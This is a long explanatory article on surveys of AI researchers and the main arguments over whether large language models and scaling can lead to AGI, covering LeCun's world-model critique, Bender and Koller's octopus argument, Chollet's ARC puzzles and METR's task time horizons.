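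Predictions were much more accurate for the questions about AGI. They matched the actual figure for the claim that recent models are steps toward AGI and came within two points on whether AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers. Michael and colleagues conclude that AGI was a known controversy, so a writer addressing NLP researchers would lose a large part of the audience by treating the claim about recent models as either obvious or absurd.

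Comparing opinions with predictions might also help show who is right. Suppose you ask a crowd whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Many people say yes and assume that nearly everyone else will too. Those who know the capital is Canberra say no, but expect many people to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than the crowd predicted, even if it loses. In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

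Applied to the metasurvey, the rule would favour the sceptics about scaling but wouldn't settle the step claim, because that claim was exactly as popular as expected. But the rule works best when a well-informed minority already knows the answer, and nobody in 2022 knew what scaling would achieve by the end of the century. Michael and colleagues note that the rule has had mixed results in predicting the future, and they don't treat surprisingly popular answers as evidence of the truth.

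### Language understanding and the step claim

Respondents' views on whether language models can understand language were among the best predictors of whether they accepted the step claim. Respondents judged the statement that some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". This was a claim about what is possible in principle, so a respondent could agree while thinking that GPT-3 understood nothing. Michael and colleagues defined neither "understand" nor "AGI". Many respondents complained that the lack of a definition of "understand" made the questions harder, but only 3 to 5 percent called any of the questions about understanding ill-posed.

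The correlation between accepting this statement and accepting the step claim was 0.42. Michael and colleagues calculated it by ordering the answers to each question from "disagree" to "agree", with the opt-outs in the middle, and comparing respondents' ranks on the two questions. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no tendency for them to rise or fall together. Squaring 0.42 gives about 0.18, so differences on one question account for roughly 18 percent of the variation in rank on the other. The correlation was the second-strongest between any two statements from different parts of the survey.

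People who thought a text-only model could understand language were also more likely to accept the scaling statement (0.30). They were less likely to think the field focused too much on scale (−0.35) or that linguistic structure was necessary (−0.38). Michael and colleagues call the two ends of this pattern the "LM optimist" and the "LM pessimist" (LM stands for language model). The optimist thinks scaling could solve most NLP problems and might lead to AGI. The pessimist thinks the field has overrated scaling, that AGI is less likely, and that researchers should look for ideas in linguistics and cognitive science.

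The correlation doesn't show why these views go together. Perhaps people who think text is enough for understanding see a language model as a primitive mind, while those who disagree see it as a clever imitation. But the link could also come from how people define the terms. Someone who defines "understand" broadly may also define "AGI" broadly, and would then agree with both statements even if they expected the same from the technology as a colleague with stricter definitions.

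Michael and colleagues warn that all their correlations are weak to moderate and that individuals don't divide neatly into camps. They checked for camps with principal component analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to vary together. The largest group, which they labelled "Scaling Maximalism", explained only 11.7 percent of the variation in the answers, and they needed 34 groups to explain 80 percent. If the field consisted of two camps, one group should have explained much of the variation.

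The claim that recent models are steps toward AGI appeared in the second group of answers, "Concern about Fast Progress", alongside the view that AGI should be a priority. It wasn't among the five answers most closely tied to "Scaling Maximalism". Optimists about language models were more likely to accept the claim, but some researchers seem to have accepted it because progress worried them.

### Has anyone asked again?

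By the time Michael and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed version of their paper in July 2023, they were already warning that opinions might have changed. GPT-4 had come out, and the Microsoft group that tested it had called it a step toward AGI. Models had kept improving with more training data, which supported the optimists about scaling. But a sceptic could point out that the best models also relied on newer techniques that went beyond scaling, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

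No later survey appears to have repeated the question. The closest in scale and subject is by a team at University College London, which invited AI preprint authors to take part in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that 51 percent agreed that AGI "is inevitable", 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent chose neither. The first publication from the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists a "sense of technological inevitability" among its findings.

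The 51 percent isn't comparable with the earlier 57 percent, because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher can think that AGI is inevitable but that language models are a dead end, or that language models are a major step but that a war or a ban might prevent the remaining ones. O'Donovan and colleagues also offered a neutral answer, while Michael and colleagues pushed respondents to choose a side. Without the neutral answers, agreement in 2024 rises to 68 percent, which is above the 2022 figure. Neither survey gave respondents a definition of AGI.

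Later surveys have asked related questions. Højer and colleagues found that 29 percent of their respondents considered current NLP systems "intelligent", but a system can be a step toward general intelligence without being intelligent itself. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reports that 37 percent of researchers polled at an AGI workshop, held at a machine-learning conference in 2024, thought AGI was more than 20 years away. The organisers asked about dates, so the result doesn't show whether respondents expected language models to contribute to AGI.

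The AAAI survey is the easiest to mistake for an update. Fortune (2025) presented the survey's result as support for a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that just scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. Both the remark and the survey question concern the sufficiency claim.

Even repeating the 2022 statement verbatim wouldn't reliably measure how opinion has changed, because "recent developments" would now refer to different models. Someone who disagreed in 2022 and agreed today might still think that GPT-3 wasn't a step toward AGI. A new survey would have to ask about both the old and the new models to distinguish a change of mind from a change in the technology.

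## Do researchers think current methods are enough?

Researchers mostly think not, though how firmly they say so depends on the question. In AAAI's survey, about three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, about half said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only a fifth said outright that current methods would be enough. Most of Højer and colleagues' respondents doubted even that systems like today's could become intelligent.

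### Scaling up current approaches

Francesca Rossi, then president of AAAI, chose the 24 members of the panel, who wrote chapters on 17 topics. She also wanted the views of the wider AAAI community, so the association's staff sent out a survey on the same topics. AAAI reports that 67 percent of the 475 respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students. A little over half were in North America, with most of the rest split between Asia and Europe.

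The survey's date matters because AI methods were changing quickly at the time. The panel began work in summer 2024, and by 7 March 2025 the news site AIhub (2025) had reported on the finished study, which Rossi announced at AAAI's annual conference. People must have responded between those dates, probably in the later part of the period, because the panel had to settle on its topics before anyone could write questions about them.

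O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

The 76 percent is the share of researchers who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", not the probability that scaling will fail to produce AGI, so it can include people with very different estimates. A researcher who gave scaling a one-in-four chance of producing AGI would presumably have answered "unlikely", and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance might have answered "very unlikely". A one-in-four chance of getting AGI just by building bigger data centres would be a good reason to prepare for it.

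TechSpot presented the result as the view of 76 percent of 475 researchers, or 361 people. The number is probably much smaller, because respondents answered questions only on the topics they chose. Nearly all the percentages AAAI gives for its ethics questions correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160 (58.75 percent, for example, is 94 people), so about a third of respondents seem to have chosen ethics. Embodied AI drew 31 percent of respondents and reasoning drew 55 percent. If the share who answered the scaling question was in that range, the 76 percent represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

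That is still a clear majority. Even with only 147 answers, the low end of that range, the margin of error for a random sample would be about seven points. Self-selection is a bigger problem, which AAAI warns about in the chapter on embodied AI, where about three-quarters of the people who chose the topic said it was relevant to their own research. People who choose to answer questions about AGI may be more excited about it, or more tired of hearing about it, than other researchers.

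### Neural networks and symbolic methods

IBM's *Beyond big models* reports that most respondents also thought deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, would not be enough on its own to reach AGI. Højer and colleagues cite the AAAI report for similar scepticism.

Someone could think that today's neural networks will never become AGI, however large they get, but that a new kind of network would. Doubting that neural networks alone are enough goes further, because it means expecting the new kind to fail too unless engineers combine it with something else.

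The usual candidate is symbolic AI, which applies fixed rules to explicit statements. Given that all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, a symbolic program derives that whales breathe air, and if its rules are sound, the conclusion must follow. An LLM would almost certainly give the same answer, but because training made that answer likely, and nothing guarantees that its next answer will be right. The AAAI report's chapter on reasoning calls this "plausible" reasoning, as opposed to formal reasoning with guarantees.

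AAAI asked respondents what percentage of AI techniques, at minimum, would have to be symbolic to reach human-level reasoning. About 62 percent of those who answered said at least half, including 25 percent who said three-quarters or more. The other 38 percent said a quarter or less.

It's unclear what "half" means here. Suppose an LLM proposes a delivery route and a short program checks it against the shops' opening hours. The program might do half of the steps but only a millionth of the computation. The question was also only about reasoning, which is one of several abilities AGI would need. Of the people who answered this group of questions, 79 percent said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so many of them may work on symbolic systems. Their answers probably reflect a preference for combined systems more than an estimate of a real quantity.

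The respondents weren't simply defining reasoning in a way that excludes LLMs. Only 24 percent said that a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, and only 37 percent said that it must guarantee correctness. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38 percent accepted that a process could be reasoning without a formal system and solver, but thought that at least half of the techniques needed to reach human level would be symbolic.

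### Are language models a dead end?

AAAI asked survey respondents whether scaling would be enough to reach AGI, not whether it was a mistake. The headline in The Decoder made the result sound like a rejection of language models, and Gizmodo reported that, according to a panel of hundreds of researchers, the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way". Gizmodo also confused the panel, which had 24 members, with the hundreds of researchers who answered the survey.

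Finding out whether researchers consider LLMs a dead end would require asking them whether AGI, if anyone builds it, will contain an LLM or something descended from one. Someone in the 76 percent could answer either way.

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs before we’ll get to AGI". He thought AI systems still needed to learn from just a few examples, keep learning continuously, remember things better over long periods, and improve at reasoning and planning. He also sets a high bar for AGI, which he thinks should have every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of great scientists and artists. Hassabis would therefore probably have sided with the 76 percent. But his company builds Gemini, one of the best-known LLMs, so it presumably thinks LLMs are worth the investment.

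Other answers in the AAAI survey suggest that many respondents had a combination of symbolic methods and neural networks in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 77 percent rated the importance of integrating learning and reasoning approaches at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Three-quarters also put the minimum share of symbolic methods below 75 percent, which could still leave a substantial share for neural networks.

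Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, describe what such combinations might look like. After round-table discussions with AI researchers, including AAAI Fellows, they sketched six directions that AI research might take. In one, neuro-symbolic AI, an LLM can stay in the system while other software uses logic and specialist knowledge to remove false statements from its output. The LLM can also call a symbolic program when needed. In another, multi-agent AI, one agent might plan, another write code and another criticise the result. Jensen and colleagues contrast this with relying on a single large LLM, but the agents could easily be LLMs themselves. Some of the other directions, such as quantum AI, rely much less on language models.

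Jensen and colleagues wanted to correct the belief that "AI is done, except for the scaling". The 76 percent also reject that belief, but one can reject it without thinking the field must start from scratch. The AAAI panel's list of unanswered questions includes how best to integrate LLMs with symbolic reasoning, and whether AGI-level reasoning will require breakthroughs beyond both.

Some of the 76 percent surely think language models are a dead end, but their answers to the question about scaling don't show how many.

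### Are current or future systems intelligent?

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer and colleagues invited researchers to take a survey through social media, mailing lists in several fields and their own contacts. They received 303 complete responses. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish, and many of them stopped when the questions moved from their background to intelligence. Højer and colleagues suspect that even people interested enough to volunteer found it hard to say what they meant by "intelligence".

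Respondents first judged whether current LLM-based systems are intelligent. They then considered whether future systems "based on similar technology" will meet their criteria if current ones don't.

| | Strongly agree (%) | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Strongly disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current LLM-based systems are intelligent | 3 | 27 | 40 | 31 |
| Future systems on similar technology will be | 7 | 33 | 44 | 16 |

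About 29 percent agreed about current systems, and about 40 percent about future ones. Strong disagreement fell by half, but most of the people who softened their answer still disagreed. Højer and colleagues note that this could just mean people are reluctant to commit to a prediction.

Of this survey's questions, the one about future systems comes closest to the sufficiency claim. "Similar technology" covers more than scaling, since an LLM with a new kind of memory might well count as similar. The 60 percent who disagreed were therefore sceptical about a wider range of systems than AAAI had asked about.

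Intelligence isn't simply an easier target than AGI, though, because some researchers judge it by different criteria. Højer and colleagues also asked respondents which animals and machines on a list were intelligent. LLM-based chatbots ranked below ants and above amoebas, and agents built on LLMs ranked slightly below the chatbots. An ant can't summarise a contract, so respondents who ranked ants above chatbots must have been considering something other than breadth of ability. Thirty-five percent of respondents thought consciousness was relevant to intelligence, but most definitions of AGI don't mention it. A researcher could therefore expect a future LLM to do every desk job and still not consider it intelligent.

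Respondents also chose which criteria mattered for their use of the word "intelligence" and which ones current LLM-based systems did not meet. The table gives a selection.

| Criterion | Meaning given in the survey | Relevant (%) | Lacking in LLMs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Handling new types of data and situations | 86 | 54 |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks | 83 | 55 |
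| Reasoning | Logical inference | 83 | 59 |
| Knowledge acquisition | Learning or gaining knowledge and skills | 79 | 44 |
| Problem solving | Solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74 | 32 |
| Planning | Anticipating events and organising actions | 70 | 58 |
| Embodiment | Being situated in a physical environment | 23 | 53 |

Respondents agreed much more about which abilities intelligence requires than about whether LLMs have them. More than four-fifths chose generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as requirements, but only a little over half found each lacking in LLMs. They were least critical of LLMs' problem solving in a familiar domain. This fits the common view that LLMs do well on tasks like those in their training data and less well on unfamiliar ones.

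The figures for what LLMs lack may be too low. ChatGPT has no body, but 47 percent of respondents didn't mark embodiment as lacking. Some probably marked an ability as lacking only if they thought a system ought to have it. If respondents skipped other boxes for similar reasons, the share who think LLMs can't generalise properly may be higher than the 54 percent that Højer and colleagues reported.

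Several respondents complained about having to give yes-or-no answers. One wrote that LLMs know more and understand language better than any earlier system, and are more intelligent in those respects, but that no threshold separates intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. About 62 percent of respondents thought that no adequate test of intelligence exists. Tests of generalisation, such as Chollet's ARC, were the most popular of the available options, at 37 percent.

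### What counts as a current method?

In the summer of 2024, "current approaches" would have suggested a model like GPT-4. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, that September, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper in January 2025 on how it had trained its own. The AAAI survey must have taken place during these months, so some respondents may have been thinking of GPT-4 and others of o1.

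The panel seems to have seen reasoning models more as a promising line of research than as standard practice. The AAAI report's chapter on reasoning cites DeepSeek's paper, but discusses "large reasoning models" under research challenges, next to neuro-symbolic approaches. According to The Decoder, the panel also found that current systems still had fundamental shortcomings, such as their inability to keep learning, despite recent progress on reasoning.

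By October 2026, reasoning models and agents were standard, so "current methods" covered much more than in early 2024. A researcher might believe that AGI requires an LLM with three additions: long chains of reasoning, the ability to act through other software, and learning that continues after training. In early 2024, she would have said that current methods weren't enough. She would still say so in 2026, after developers had made two of the additions. If someone made the third in 2029, she would say that current methods were enough, without having changed her mind about what AGI requires. Support for the claim that current methods are enough can therefore rise without anyone becoming more optimistic about scaling.

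Cybernews ran its poll online from 1 to 9 October 2026, after many of these changes had happened. Playtech reports that about 44 percent of respondents were from Europe, 26 percent from Asia and 21 percent from North America. To count as AGI in this poll, a system had to match a well-educated person and handle tasks unlike those it originally trained on.

Of the 103 respondents, 54 (52 percent) said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 20 (19 percent) said that current methods were enough, and 27 (26 percent) said that they might be. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the poll can't establish that most researchers think a breakthrough is necessary.

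Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. According to Playtech, 23 people (22.3 percent) said that AGI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough to produce it. If AGI already exists, current methods must be enough. The difference is three people, which is 3 percent of a poll this small. Perhaps a few people thought that current methods had only arguably produced AGI, or perhaps they rushed through the questions.

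Researchers who think AGI requires a breakthrough may still expect it soon. Of the 103 people who took part, 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 said that it would take a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have given both answers. How soon they expect a breakthrough depends a lot on what they consider fundamental. Someone who thinks reasoning models were a fundamental breakthrough has seen one recently and may expect another soon, while someone who thinks they were a refinement of GPT-4 may be waiting for something as important as the invention of the neural network.

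### Why the results don't show a trend

Scepticism seems to decline steadily across these figures, but they may not be directly comparable. In 2022, 83 percent of the NLP researchers who took a side rejected the claim that scaling would solve practically any important problem in their field. The later figures are 76, 60 and 52 percent.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Sceptical answer |
|---|---|---|
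| AAAI, between summer 2024 and March 2025 | How likely scaling up current approaches is to yield AGI | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Højer and colleagues, November 2024–January 2025 | Whether future systems on similar technology will be intelligent | 60% disagreed or strongly disagreed |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Whether current methods are enough for AGI | 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough |

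But AAAI and Højer and colleagues ran their surveys at about the same time, so a change of opinion can hardly explain the 16-point gap between their results. The gap must come mainly from who answered and what they were asked. The same causes could easily explain the 24-point gap between AAAI and Cybernews, even though those two surveys were more than a year and a half apart.

The answer options alone could account for much of the gap. A researcher who gives current methods a 30 percent chance of leading to AGI would have answered "unlikely" to AAAI's question, which puts her among the sceptics. In the Cybernews survey, she could have answered that current methods might be enough, which takes her out of the sceptical group. Another researcher, who expects AGI to come from dozens of modest improvements in method, would doubt that scaling is enough but wouldn't think a fundamental breakthrough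 is necessary.

Højer and colleagues see a shift in opinion on a related question, whether models can understand language. In 2022, the NLP researchers were evenly split over whether a text-only model could do so. In the later survey, only 36 percent marked language understanding as lacking in current systems. Opinion may have shifted, but the 2022 statement was about what some text-only model could do in principle, while the later question was about systems people were already using. Leaving an item unmarked also may not mean that respondents thought current systems had it, since nearly half didn't mark ChatGPT as lacking a body, which was on the same list.

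## Why do researchers disagree about language models?

Supporters and critics of LLMs disagree about whether developers can fill the gaps in today's models by building on LLMs or need to start from something else. Supporters mostly accept that the gaps are serious, and critics mostly accept that the models are useful. Yann LeCun, one of the harshest critics, told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that there is a market for today's models but that they will never lead to human-level intelligence.

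### The case for language models

One of the three premises behind the case is that a network trained to predict text acquires broad abilities, including many that nobody trained it for directly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy*) that a network trained on internet text picks up facts and, separately, develops general procedures, such as spotting a pattern in its input and continuing it. Those procedures let an LLM learn a new task from a few examples. Karpathy thinks the memorised facts may get in the way, and he would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

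"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", published in March 2023, is the best-known early evidence for the view that large language models are a step toward AGI. The Microsoft group behind it worried that GPT-4 had seen the standard tests during training, so they made up their own. They asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 did well enough that they called it an early and incomplete version of AGI. Outsiders couldn't repeat most of the tests, because the group had used a version of GPT-4 that the public never got. The paper also described GPT-4 as bad at planning ahead, and suggested that further progress toward AGI might need something beyond next-word prediction.

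Another premise is that models keep improving as developers add computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the average penalty for wrong predictions falls smoothly as computing power grows, over a very wide range. In their fit, the penalty is proportional to

C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computing power used well. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the penalty by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11 percent reduction. Halving the penalty takes 2^20 times as much, or about a million times. The improvement is therefore predictable but expensive, and the formula doesn't say which abilities a model gains along the way.

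Reinforcement learning gives developers a second way to use computing power, and it works better on a better starting model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this point in remarks that R&D World reported in 2026. A model that solves a hard problem once in ten attempts gives the training program far more to reward than one that solves it once in ten thousand. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked his March 2025 forecast that four things would keep working through 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, letting models reason for longer, and building better software around them. All four have kept working so far, and he underestimated what they would achieve by the end of 2026.

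The last premise is that models can already do things that people once said they never would. For example, LLM-based systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

Even if all three premises are true, AGI doesn't follow unless the remaining gaps are similar to the ones developers have already closed. Supporters usually argue from history that they are similar, citing above all *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton found the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped at first. Progress then stalled, and a general method that used far more computation overtook those programs. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the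 game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later.

It's not obvious whether LLMs count as a method that relies on computation or one that relies on human knowledge. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn almost entirely from human knowledge. Sutton's essay ends by asking for AI agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but an LLM contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

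### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text there is. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of language, from meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. On their account, to understand a sentence is to recover the speaker's intent from the expression. Intents are usually about something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open, so a system that has only ever seen expressions has no way to work out which intents go with them.

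They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes excellent at predicting how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to respond to similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied because she assumes a person is at the other end. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails here because it can't connect words to objects it has never encountered.

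From this argument, they predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried the bear example on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which replied, "You’re not going to get away with this!" Any current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears. Supporters of LLMs can therefore argue that the prediction failed, and that the octopus would have passed the test if it had read enough about sticks, bears and coconuts.

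Bender and Koller anticipated part of this reply. They thought people always have new things to say, so a system that doesn't understand meaning would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But that assumes the system memorises whole exchanges. A network that has learned reusable procedures, as Karpathy describes, can respond to a message nobody has sent before.

A better defence of language models is that current ones don't learn only from form. Bender and Koller excluded several kinds of training from their argument in advance, accepting that a system might learn meaning from text combined with photographs, or from data about whether a conversation succeeded. They said that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn to execute a program, because it had never seen one run. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should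 give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could conceivably learn meaning from those tests if somebody equipped it to recognise them. Developers now train models on captioned images and on the results of executing code, so the argument could be correct and still not apply to the models people use.

Bender and Koller did not rule out LLMs as a step, and wrote that large language models might well become important components of a system that really understands language. Bender has not softened her criticism since. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna dismiss most of the industry's claims about intelligence as hype.

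### World models and planning

LeCun's objection concerns the physical world. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) covers an April 2026 lecture in which he defined a "world model" as a model that takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the resulting state. A system with a world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in it, comparing the predicted results with its goal, and carrying out the best sequence. LeCun thinks almost no LLM-based agents can do this, and he considers it ineffective and dangerous for them to choose actions without being able to predict the consequences.

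Yann LeCun thinks text can't supply a world model because it contains too little information about the world. *杨立昆*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his calculation. A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. By his estimate, the child has taken in as much data through her eyes as such a model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet.

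The comparison doesn't prove much. Most of those 115 terabytes are redundant, because a wall looks the same from one second to the next, while people write text to record what is worth knowing. Children blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence. LeCun could reply that they learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement instead.

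Some of his predictions have failed. In a podcast interview in January 2022 he described an object resting on a table. If you push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun said that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. ChatGPT got it right within the year. In 2023 he argued that mistakes must pile up in long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and there is no way back, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

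(1 − e)^n

If each token had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37 percent of the time and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never. Reasoning models regularly write that much, and their answers are better as a result. The calculation assumes that no error can be undone, but these models often notice a mistake, go back and try another approach.

LeCun's prediction about robots has held up much better. At Davos in January 2026, he said that LLMs had succeeded because "language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). They can pass the bar exam, he said, but we still don't have domestic robots or cars that drive themselves everywhere. He repeated this in Seoul in October. A teenager can learn to drive in hours, he said, but no machine can (IT之家, *“AI 教父”杨立昆*).

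In the same remarks, LeCun granted that LLMs are excellent at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences. His objection is therefore narrower than it sounds. A system that could do all the desk work in an office but couldn't load a dishwasher would fall far short of HLMI, yet satisfy several definitions of AGI.

LeCun is less confident in the alternative than in his criticism of LLMs. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* notes that in 2025 he was advising researchers not to work on LLMs at all. But he told an audience at Brown that, at the very best, the field might be convinced within five years that it was on a good path to human-level intelligence. He also has money at stake. After leaving Meta in November 2025, he founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models, partly from Gamble's own firm. Most of the prominent people on the other side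 have a financial stake too, because they run companies that sell LLMs.

### Unfamiliar problems

Chollet's objection follows from his view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. He thinks an LLM stores a huge number of patterns and small procedures, and that a prompt retrieves the ones that fit. This works for any task that resembles something in the training data. If he is right, an LLM should fail at a task that requires a new procedure, and storing more of the old ones shouldn't help.

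Chollet's ARC puzzles test this directly. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. One rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with the colour of its smallest neighbour. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising solutions doesn't help. For several years the results supported Chollet. LLMs grew enormously between 2020 and 2024, but GPT-4o still solved only about 5 percent of the puzzles.

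In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 percent on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, and 88 percent with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He said that making GPT-4 bigger could not have produced this result, and that o3 worked because it searched through possible chains of reasoning for each puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation he set up with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Scores on it rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026.

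These results show that LLM-based systems can solve puzzles they haven't seen before, but not how far that ability extends. Developers knew what the puzzles looked like and could generate millions of similar ones for training, so a system might become very good at new grid puzzles without becoming good at unfamiliar problems in general. ARC Prize has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, and the first scores in March 2026 were again below one percent.

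Chollet can fairly claim he was right that scaling the methods of 2023 wouldn't be enough. But in 2024 he also said that the industry's focus on LLMs had set back AGI by five to ten years (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). That claim is harder to defend now, because the systems that solved his puzzles soon afterwards were built on LLMs. He has kept working on the alternative, and in 2025 he and Knoop started Ndea, a company that combines neural networks with programs that search for other programs.

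### Reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that LLMs will never be dependable enough. In an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society, quoted in R&D World, he gave examples of image generators that mislabel the parts of an elephant or draw five hands when asked for three. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks go wrong when a problem differs from the ones in their training data. He thinks this is because an LLM relies on a single mechanism for everything, while the human mind has different parts that work in different ways. So he recommends hybrid systems, and specialised ones such as AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

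In 2022 Marcus predicted that scaling would not solve these problems. He compares scaling laws to Moore's law, which described a trend in computer chips until the trend slowed. As evidence that gains from scaling have started to slow too, he cites Meta's Llama 4, which disappointed people, and GPT-5, which he called "just okay".

Brockman agrees that models are uneven, or "jagged", and says they still fail at some basic tasks. But he says their worst performance keeps improving along with their best. He expects that within a couple of years models will be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though they will still be much better at some than at others.

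METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has data that bear on both claims. It times human experts on various software tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often on tasks that take the experts longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50 percent time horizon.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
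|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the recent values by up to 20 percent. GPT-5's time horizon was more than three times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six months earlier, so the trend continued even though GPT-5 may have disappointed people.

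The last value is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR, where Cotra works, has few tasks that long and often has to guess how long people would take on them. Still, in January she expected the best time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, and by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

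A model that fails half the time isn't much use unless someone checks all its work, so METR also reports an 80 percent time horizon. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. If the model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, as in LeCun's formula, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, or roughly an hour and a half. The real figure is far lower because the model failed at some quite short tasks and succeeded at some very long ones, so the length of a task was a poor guide to whether the model could do it. This is what Marcus means by unreliability and Brockman by jaggedness.

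But reliability is improving too. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that models can complete 80 percent of the time, was doubling about every four months. If the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons both keep growing at that rate, models will do a task 80 percent of the time about 14 months after they can do it half the time. Marcus would point out that many jobs require 99 percent reliability or better, and researchers can't yet use METR's tasks to measure how far the 99 percent horizon lags behind the other two.

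### Learning on the job

An LLM's parameters stay fixed during use, so the model is unchanged once a conversation ends and the software clears its input. It lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience.

Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that one of the main reasons LLM agents couldn't yet replace an employee or an intern was that "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". Patel gave figures for Meta's Llama 3 that help explain the problem. The version with 70 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at about 0.07 bits of storage in the parameters for each token. For each token in its input, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of temporary data, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy therefore compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of a book read a year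 ago, and its input to working memory. An LLM can't gradually turn what is in its working memory into lasting knowledge, as a person can.

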